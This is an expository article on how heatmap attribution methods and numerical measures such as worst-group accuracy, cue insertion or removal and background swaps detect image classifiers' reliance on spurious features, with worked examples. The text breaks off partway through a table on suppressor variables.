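# Heatmaps and numerical measures for detecting when image classifiers rely on spurious features

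## Spurious features and relevance heatmaps

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "waterbird" and "landbird", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to link pixels to labels from large numbers of labelled examples. The examples do not mark which part of a picture the label refers to. If waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, the water predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does, and a network can reach high accuracy by using either.

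The water is then a spurious feature, or cue, which is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A classifier that relies on a cue can fail in settings where the cue no longer predicts the label. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a 2018 case in which a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, from which the network could predict how common the disease was.

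Researchers use heatmaps and numerical measures to look for reliance on spurious features. A heatmap, also called a saliency or relevance map, shows how much each pixel or region of an image contributes to the model's output. A numerical measure quantifies the model's reliance on a spurious feature by how much the output changes when someone adds the feature, removes it or breaks its link to the label.

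### Which features count as spurious

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, call a signal spurious if it predicts the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data. For example, a hospital tag on a hand X-ray is spurious if it predicts the patient's age in the training set, because it has no clinical bearing on age. In their view, only someone who knows the domain can judge whether a signal is spurious.

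The same feature can be spurious for one task and relevant for another. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), notes that if the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. More careful data collection would remove the signature but not the water.

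Spurious features are hard to define more strictly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about choosing algorithms rather than classifying images, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. Taken literally, this definition excludes some textbook cases. For example, networks use the background to classify a clearly visible bird, even though the background adds no information about the label beyond what the bird provides. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. The papers objected to a correlation because it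 was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise, was not what a human would use, or could do harm. All four objections apply to the metal token, which is perhaps why writers cite it so often. Many cues are less clear-cut, and measuring a classifier's reliance on a cue does not establish whether that reliance is a fault.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses reliance

Developers usually split one pool of images at random into a training set and a test set, so the test images carry the same correlations as the training images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) raises this as a limitation of earlier studies of chest X-ray models, whose randomly split test data had the same biases as the training data.

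The Waterbirds benchmark consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists 4,555 training images whose background matches the bird and 240 whose background does not. A rule that looked only at the background would therefore score 95% on a test set with the same mix. Trained networks do use the bird to some extent, but their average accuracy still hides large differences between combinations of bird and background. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports that conventionally trained networks had an average accuracy of 96.8% on Waterbirds, but 75.8% on the combination where they did worst, a figure known as worst-group accuracy.

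Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a demonstration from December 2022, makes the same point with two classifiers of cats and dogs. On 50 test images in which every cat picture has a watermark in the corner, the classifiers are hard to tell apart. On images without watermarks, one still recognises cats, while the other labels almost everything a dog.

A person who looked closely could have spotted that watermark, but Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, used a cue that people cannot see. They recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 22 different JPEG settings, and varied how strongly each class was linked to one setting. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same pattern and eventually fell on the original test images. A developer who had only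 the matching test set would have mistaken the growing reliance on compression for an improvement in the classifier.

### Presence, encoding and reliance

It is easy to confuse three claims about a cue: that the image contains it, that the model encodes it, and that the model's output depends on it. A model encodes a cue if someone can recover the cue from the network's internal activations, usually by training a simple classifier (a probe) on them. An image can contain a cue that the model doesn't encode, and the model can encode a cue that doesn't affect its output.

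In the JPEG experiment, every image contained compression traces, but the network encoded almost nothing about them when the compression settings were unrelated to the class. Stojnić and colleagues assigned the settings at random, and a probe on the network's features could then identify them only at about chance level.

Encoding without reliance misleads researchers more often, because probes are easy to run and their results look like evidence of use. In a toy example from Glocker and colleagues, a network trained to classify colour may hold features from which a new final layer can predict shape perfectly, although the colour prediction gives shape no weight. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained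 many networks to detect fluid around the lungs and measured how well a probe could recover the patient's age from each. They compared networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The performance of those trained on age-balanced data differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's life, compared with 47% for those trained on data where age and disease were correlated.

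A network can also encode the object itself without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an easy image (a handwritten 0 or 1) on top of a harder one (for example, a coat or a dress) and made both predict the label perfectly in training. On test images where the two halves disagreed, the network scored 0%, so it was following the digit alone. Yet when the harder image was clothing, a new final layer trained on the same features classified it with high accuracy. Retraining the final layer in this way has since become a standard repair, and it changes which features the network relies on without changing the features themselves. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that this retraining does not reduce how easily a linear probe can recover the spurious attribute.

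A weak probe result also doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, trained to count simple shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in activations from another image didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the swap changed the answer. Glocker and colleagues tested their necessary condition on the features just before the output, so it should be read as a claim about those features and not about any given place inside a network.

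Only an intervention settles whether the output depends on the cue. Wang and Lu use a simple form of it. They take the score of the predicted class on the original image and subtract the score on a matched image without the cue:

Δ = f(x) − f(x without the cue)

A positive difference means that the cue supported the prediction. The label need not change.

### How attribution methods compute a heatmap

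An attribution method computes the scores in a heatmap. The formulas below follow a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In each, x is the image, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and f(x) is the model's score for one chosen class.

**Input gradient.** The method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, in one backward pass through the network:

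φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how sensitive the score f is to tiny changes in pixel xᵢ. It can be close to zero even for a very important pixel if the score has levelled off and small changes no longer move it. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

**SmoothGrad.** Raw gradients give speckled maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes the gradient for each and takes the average:

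φᵢ = average over noise ε of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

If the gradients keep their signs, their average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. This is not true for the many implementations that average absolute values instead.

**Integrated gradients.** The user picks a baseline image x′, often all black. The method moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps (typically 20 to 300), averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies by how far each pixel has moved:

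φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method divides a known total among the pixels. A pixel that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, so a black cue cannot appear in the heatmap when the baseline is black.

**Guided backpropagation** computes the input gradient with an altered backward pass. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks the gradient wherever it is negative. The resulting maps are sharper, but they are no longer the derivative of the model's score.

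**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP begins with the class score at the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Practitioners use several variants of the rule, often different ones at different depths, and these produce different heatmaps.

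**Grad-CAM.** A convolutional network's last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, or channels, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM computes relevance on a coarse grid, then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For a ResNet-50 network and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. Position in the grid may also be a poor guide to position in the image. Wang and Lu replaced a network's activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image, one layer at a time. In a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the swap typically stopped undoing the cue's effect about 61% of the way through the network, after traces of the cue had spread to other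 positions. Grad-CAM uses activations from well beyond that depth. This suggests that its heatmap could show a cue's influence away from the cue, though Wang and Lu did not test Grad-CAM.

**Occlusion, LIME and SHAP.** These methods change the image and watch the output, and they need no access to the network's insides. Occlusion slides a patch across the picture and records the fall in score at each position:

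φ = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

LIME switches off random sets of image regions, records the classifier's scores, and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The model's coefficients form the heatmap. SHAP gives each region its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in score when the region is added, taken over every possible order of adding regions to an empty image. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations for d regions, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 regions, so in practice SHAP uses samples or approximations.

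Covering one patch at a time can miss a spurious feature much larger than the patch. In Google PAIR's demonstration, occlusion with large boxes highlighted the watermark, but small boxes did not because each left most of the watermark visible.

| Method | Question | Resolution | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How fast would the score change if this pixel changed slightly? | Pixel | Yes, though maps often show absolute values |
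| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies of the image | Pixel | Depends on the variant |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the score's rise above the baseline belongs to this pixel? | Pixel | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels feed the units that push the score up? | Pixel | Yes, after filtering out negative signals inside the network |
| LRP | How much of the score flows back to this pixel? | Pixel | Yes under the basic rule |
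| Grad-CAM | Where do the channels that favour this class respond? | Cell of the last convolutional layer | No, only support for the class remains |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall when a patch covers this spot? | Patch | Yes |
| LIME | What weight does this region have in a simple imitation of the model? | Region | Yes |
| SHAP | How much does this region add, averaged over all orders? | Usually region | Yes |

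### A scorer with two regions

A very small model is enough to make these methods disagree. Suppose a scorer receives two numbers: o, the strength of bird-like features in the object region, and b, the strength of water-like features in the background. Its waterbird score is

f = 3o + b

and it answers "waterbird" whenever the score exceeds 3. An image arrives with a half-hidden bird on open water, o = 0.5 and b = 4. The score is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5.

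| Quantity | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | 4 |
| Fall in score when the region is set to 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Fall in score when the region is set to its average (o = 1, b = 3) | −1.5 | 1 |

The gradient is three times as large for the object as for the background, but gradient times input attributes 4 of the 5.5 points to the background. Removal tests agree with gradient times input, since removing the background lowers the score to 1.5 and changes the answer, while removing the bird lowers it only to 4 and leaves the answer the same. All of these figures are correct. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, and for this scorer it is the same for every image, with or without water.

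The values also depend on what replaces the removed part of the image. If an average background replaces the water, the score falls by 1 instead of 4. The bird's value becomes negative, because this bird is fainter than average and replacing it with an average one would raise the score. For a linear scorer like this one, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP all give the values in the row for the chosen replacement, so their maps would differ only if they used different replacements.

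If an image contains no water (b = 0), gradient times input gives the background a score of exactly zero. The model still depends on water as much as before, and the missing 4 points may be why it gets the bird wrong. Real heatmaps can also fail to show that a model relies on a feature when the feature is absent from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch added to the training pictures. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because the test image did not contain one. In the PAIR demonstration, half of the training cats had watermarks. When the model misclassified cats without watermarks, very few maps highlighted the empty corner.

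Someone looking at a heatmap could draw the opposite conclusion from someone who calculates the attribution share, which is the portion of the total score that falls inside a chosen region. Suppose the bird covers 10,000 pixels and the background 40,000, and the gradient-times-input scores are spread evenly within each region, at 0.00015 per bird pixel and 0.0001 per background pixel. The bird looks brighter on the map, but the background's attribution share is 73%.

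Kirichenko and colleagues found that the linear form approximately holds on Waterbirds, where a network's class scores are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. Other models combine regions in ways that a sum cannot represent. Sarpong and Commey work through the case f = o · b with both values at 1, which corresponds to a model that needs bird and water together. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes half the score to each region, yet removing the background reduces the score to zero. Both results describe the model correctly, but someone who read the 50% share as a measure of reliance would underestimate the model's reliance on the background by a factor of two.

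### Confirming a number, or replacing it

To measure reliance directly, someone has to suspect a particular cue and then obtain either images with the cue removed or a test set that controls how the cue is related to the label. Neither may exist for a hospital's archive of scans. A heatmap requires only the model and one image, and it may point to a cue that nobody had suspected, which largely explains why heatmaps are popular.

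A heatmap shows locations, but some cues have no location of their own. One of PAIR's models told animals apart by their colour, and its maps highlighted faces and bodies, as the maps of a model using valid features might. JPEG traces are also hard to localise because they cover the whole picture. In theory, heatmaps can also give credit to suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the label themselves but help a model cancel out noise. Sarpong and Commey caution that most attribution scores can be read as causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Even *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which builds a shortcut test from heatmaps of a whole dataset, describes its evidence as correlational.

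Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless allow heatmaps a limited role. They advise that a practitioner can use one to confirm reliance on a visible cue, but only if the practitioner already suspects the cue and computes the map on images that contain it, for the class associated with it. Such a practitioner has a hypothesis and perhaps a measurement as well. A hospital with no controlled test set and no suspected cue is a harder case. Can a heatmap confirm a numerical finding of reliance, and can it replace one where none exists?

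## Numerical measures of reliance on a spurious feature

Researchers measure reliance on a spurious feature in five main ways. They compare accuracy across groups of images, add or remove the feature, swap backgrounds, add noise to part of the image, or cover the object and measure the remaining accuracy. Each of these measures can mislead, so a heatmap's agreement with one is only as informative as the measure itself.

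### Accuracy by group

Someone who has labelled every test image with both its class y and its cue c can compute a separate accuracy for each combination:

A(y, c) = correct predictions on images with class y and cue c / number of such images

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these values. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues justify taking the minimum by pointing out that average accuracy depends on the mix of groups. If the mix can change in any way after deployment, the worst case is a mix containing only the group on which the model is least accurate.

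Suppose a network checks 10,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. A hospital tag appears on 95% of the scans with pneumonia and on 5% of the healthy ones.

| Group (invented) | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 1,900 | 1,862 | 98% |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Healthy, tag | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Healthy, no tag | 7,600 | 7,524 | 99% |

The network's average accuracy is 96.7%, and its worst-group accuracy is 45%. The two small groups make up 5% of the scans but contain 215 of the network's 329 errors. A rule that used only the tag would score 95% on average and 0% in both small groups, so the network must also use something else in the scans.

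The 45% comes from 100 scans, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. Picking the lowest of several uncertain figures also tends to select a group that did badly by chance. Benchmark designers try to avoid this problem by including more of the rare combinations in the test set.

### How Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars supply the groups

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting each one onto a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The background matches the label for 95% of each class in the training set and half of each class in the test set.

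CelebA consists of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues could make more images of rare groups when they were pasting birds onto backgrounds, but they could not make more photographs of blond men, so blond men are rare in the test set too.

UrbanCars has two cues, the background scene and a second object. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) divided cars into urban ones, such as sedans, and country ones, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto an urban or country scene and placed an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The scene and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% and neither matches in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images,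 according to the paper's supplement, so only 20 show a car with two misleading cues.

### What worst-group figures look like in practice

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) reports accuracy on each of the four Waterbirds groups for a network trained in the ordinary way and another trained on examples from the four groups equally often. Balancing the groups required the true group labels.

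| Group | Training images | Ordinary training | Balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 91.9% |

Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 85.8% and lowered accuracy in the large groups by two or three points. Each column describes a single training run, and other researchers have obtained much higher baselines from the same type of network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, June 2026) reported 74.9% after ordinary training, averaged over five runs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, November 2026) reported 74.1%.

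Training settings can produce much larger differences. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after 300 passes through the Waterbirds training data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. Worst-group figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the training settings match.

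Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. Kumar's ordinary network has an overall accuracy of 85.8% when every test image counts equally (by coincidence, the same figure as the worst group of the balanced network). Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set, and the same four accuracies would then average 97.0%. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), one baseline averages 98.1% with training weights and 88.1% with equal weights, while its worst-group accuracy is 70.7%. Roder and Schweighofer abandoned the training weights because some of their training sets lacked the minority groups, which would therefore have had a weight of zero.

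### Two cues at once

Worst-group accuracy is less informative when an image contains two spurious cues, because the worst group is usually the one in which both cues are misleading. Li and colleagues therefore report three accuracy gaps for UrbanCars. Each gap is the average accuracy, with groups weighted by their frequency in the training set, minus the accuracy on images where only the background, only the second object, or both fail to match the car.

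| UrbanCars | Average | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

Just Train Twice trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first one misclassified. In the version shown here, it narrowed the largest gap by 17 points but widened the background gap by 8 points. Someone who checked only the worst group would see the improvement and miss the wider background gap. Li and colleagues compare this pattern to Whac-A-Mole, because reducing reliance on one cue increases reliance on another.

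Alavi offers a different explanation, which doesn't require reliance on the background to increase. In his simplified linear model, each feature adds to the score for the correct class when it matches the class and subtracts from it when it doesn't. In an invented example, the car has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the second object 2. If only the background doesn't match the class, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the model answers correctly. Retraining then removes the influence of the second object, which had happened to offset the background's. The total becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the model answers incorrectly, though the background's strength is still 3.

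Alavi found the predicted pattern in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Training on images with randomly switched watermarks raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. A wider gap for one cue is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that cue more than before. Changing only that cue in an image and observing the output is a better test.

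### Adding the cue

Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score for a cue c that points to class j. They take images without the cue that the model assigns to some other class, add the cue, and count how many move to class j:

SC(c, j) = P(model predicts j for x with c added | model does not predict j for x)

If 90 out of 100 such hand X-rays moved to the "pre-puberty" class after someone pasted in a hospital tag, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for a cue, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every class and all three of their cues. They used these labels to decide which models should produce suspicious heatmaps. The cut-offs are conventions, and a model that scores 0.5 is neither.

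The spurious score counts only moves towards the cue's class, which matters because an added cue can also damage the picture. Li and colleagues noticed that many training images of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters. They overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so part of the lost accuracy may come from damage to the pictures. The 40-point rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence of reliance, because such damage could hardly explain an improvement.

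The result also depends on how the experimenter draws the cue. When the watermark consisted of simpler Chinese characters (the numbers one to six), the ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points instead of 26.6. With Japanese text, it fell by 2.7 points. An experimenter who had tried only the Japanese text might have concluded that watermarks had little effect on accuracy.

### Removing the cue

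The drop in class score when the cue is removed, Δ, can reveal effects that the spurious score and other counts of changed predictions miss. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured patch and a border. A test that counted changed predictions detected none of the cues in three of five training runs, because whenever one cue changed, the others kept the prediction the same. Measuring the change in class score instead revealed all eight cues.

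Class scores have no common scale, however, so a drop of 2 may be large for one network and trivial for another. The edit itself may also change the score. Alavi's solution is to compare the edit with a placebo, an edit of the same kind that leaves the cue unchanged, such as replacing one water background with another. His procedure wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits when the comparison was with slight pixel changes, and none when it was with other placebos.

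Someone also has to check that the edit removed the cue. Wang and Lu discard pairs of images in which the cue is still visible, other content has changed or the edit has left obvious traces. They also keep only pairs in which Δ exceeds a threshold. The threshold suits their purpose of tracing the influence of cues that the model definitely uses, but averaging Δ over the remaining pairs would exaggerate how much the model uses cues in general.

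### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such a control into a benchmark for backgrounds. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They cut out each object with a segmentation algorithm and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

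background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

Both sets of images contain pasted objects, so the damage from cutting and pasting should largely cancel out. The figures below are for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
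|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Objects on random-class backgrounds | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Without the control, the ImageNet network's entire 19.9-point loss would appear to come from misleading backgrounds, but it lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background came from the right class. A pasted picture is unlike anything in the training data, and the same problem affects every measure that edits images.

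The two networks do about equally well on random-class backgrounds, so the difference between their gaps comes almost entirely from the same-class images. Even with the control, this could be because the ImageNet network gains less accuracy from a suitable background or because it loses more from pasting. Its much lower accuracy on backgrounds alone supports the first explanation. Xiao and colleagues also concluded that this network depends less on backgrounds, but could not find out why.

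An average gap can also hide how badly individual backgrounds mislead the network. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most damaging background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Moayeri and colleagues compare the object with the background by corrupting one at a time. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, they use 26,484 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They measure a model's accuracy with noise on the foreground (a_fg) and with noise on the background (a_bg), and combine the two into its relative foreground sensitivity:

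RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)), where ā = (a_fg + a_bg) / 2

A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given mean accuracy ā, and it adjusts for the fact that a model that resists noise well can't have a large gap. Suppose one model scores 80% with noise on the object and 96% with noise on the background. Its mean is 88%, and the largest possible gap around that mean is 24 points (76% and 100%), so its RFS is 16/24, or 0.67. A second model scores 40% and 60%. Its 20-point gap is wider, but the largest possible gap around its mean of 50% is 100 points, so its RFS is 0.2.

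The same denominator makes the measure unstable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model scores 98.5% and 99.5%, its RFS is 0.5, although the two scores differ by only one percentage point. Region size can also affect the measure, because noise of equal strength per pixel adds up to more total noise in a larger region. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with equal total noise and found nearly the same trends.

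Singla and colleagues' relative core sensitivity applies the same idea to core regions (those belonging to the object) and spurious regions. Both measures need a mask for every image. RFS also can't separate a cue from the object if they occupy the same pixels. A watermark across a carton would count as foreground, as would the face in a test of hair colour.

### Covering the object

If the object is hidden and the model still recognises the class, it must be using something else. The measure is simply the accuracy that remains, compared with chance:

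remaining accuracy = accuracy on images with the object covered − accuracy of random guessing

Random guessing on ImageNet-9 gives 11.1% accuracy, so with the object covered, the network trained on the nine classes scores 32.5 points above chance and the ImageNet network scores 6.7 points above. Researchers apply the same test to medical images by covering the organ or the lesion.

When an object is covered in an image, the shape of the covered area can reveal the object's class. One version of ImageNet-9 blacks out the object along its exact outline, leaving a silhouette. Another blacks out a rectangle, which still shows the object's size and proportions. The figures in the table come from a third version, in which Xiao and colleagues filled the rectangle with copies of the surrounding background.

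High remaining accuracy does not show that the model needs the background when the object is visible. Xiao and colleagues used pictures with random backgrounds to test, image by image, whether the object alone was enough. Networks trained on ordinary pictures classified about 35% of images correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one.

This test differs from training a new network on covered images, which Xiao and colleagues also did. Their new networks reached roughly 40% to 50% accuracy on ordinary pictures. That result shows how much the backgrounds in the dataset reveal about the class, but not whether any existing model uses them.

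The reverse test covers a single part of the object and records the drop in accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues greyed out attributes such as wheels or floppy ears, and accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. They infer that the networks rely little on these attributes. Alavi's experiment with eight cues suggests that the remaining parts may instead have made up for the missing one.

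### Cues that nobody has named

All of these measures require someone to name the cue or at least outline the object. Analyzing the training data alone cannot remove this requirement in general because, as Alavi notes, two different causal accounts of the world can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

Some methods require less labelling. Kumar blurs each training image and records whether the prediction changes. In the two small Waterbirds groups, about 70% of predictions changed, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the two large ones. The method finds exceptions to a rule without group labels, but it doesn't identify the rule. It also raises many false alarms, since only 169 of the 462 images it flagged belonged to the small groups.

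Alavi uses language models to guess the cue by comparing descriptions of images that the classifier got wrong with descriptions of images it got confidently right. The models then propose edits to test. This correctly identified the background in Waterbirds, both cues in UrbanCars and gender in CelebA. Making the edits automatically was harder, and only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type. A measurement based on such edits would understate reliance because most of the images would still contain the original cue.

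### Difficulty and reliance

A group can have low accuracy because its images are hard to classify. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the Waterbirds training set, and in Kumar's results their accuracy is lower than that of landbirds even on matching backgrounds, at 93.6% against 99.7%. Comparing groups within a class removes this difference between classes. Moving from the matching to the misleading background lowers accuracy by 36.3 points for waterbirds and 21.9 points for landbirds.

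Low accuracy can also have other causes. Networks generalise less well from 56 examples than from 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues trained one network to do well on its worst group, but its accuracy still fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Some labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds in the benchmark are really landbirds. Classifying them correctly would lower a network's measured accuracy.

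Roder and Schweighofer's tests of general-purpose models are ambiguous for a similar reason. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds without training on the benchmark. Its overall accuracy was only 60.0%, so it may have relied on the background or just been poor at telling the birds apart. Qwen3-VL, which can follow written instructions, reached 70.6% in its worst group when prompted to ignore the background.

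A reference model, trained for the same task on data in which the cue does not predict the label, helps to distinguish reliance on the cue from the difficulty of the test images. Xiao and colleagues trained one on images of objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate than the ordinary network on test images with random backgrounds, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets in which the object was visible.

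In the invented X-ray example, the network's accuracy on pneumonia is 53 points lower without the tag than with it. Suppose a reference model, for which the tag was not useful in training, scores 70% on the untagged pneumonia scans. Those scans are then hard even for the reference model, and the network scores 25 points lower. This comparison assumes that the two models are otherwise equally good, which they may not be. Xiao and colleagues' reference model, for example, did worse than the ordinary network on unedited pictures.

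### The predictor and its inner layers

All of these scores describe a complete predictor, whose features may still encode a cue that it doesn't rely on. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with a method that minimises the loss of the worst group, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for a network with ordinary training. A probe could still predict gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy.

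The 86.3% score is still correct for the original predictor but does not apply to a new one, so anyone who reuses the network's features for a new task has to measure reliance again.

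## What theory says a heatmap can and cannot prove

Unlike numerical measures of reliance, which derive an experiment from a definition, most attribution methods start with a procedure and leave users to decide what a high score means. Many users take a bright region to mean both that the model uses the region and that the region helps to predict the label. One of these claims can be true when the other is false, even for a model with only two inputs.

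### A feature that helps without predicting the label

Suppose a model has to tell pale birds from dark ones. Let z be +1 for a pale bird and −1 for a dark one. The light also varies between photographs, and it shifts the brightness of the whole scene by η, which is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability for both kinds of bird. The model receives the brightness of the bird and of the background:

x₁ = z + η (bird)

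x₂ = η

The background alone predicts the label no better than chance. The bird's brightness alone allows at most 67% accuracy, because a pale bird in dim light looks the same as a dark bird in average light. Subtracting one from the other gives the right answer every time:

f = x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z

The background's weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the bird's weight of 1, although the background contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The table shows gradient times input for three photographs of a pale bird. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same values, and so does SHAP if it replaces a removed region with its average.

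| Light | Bird x₁ | Background x₂ | Score | Bird's attribution | Background's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
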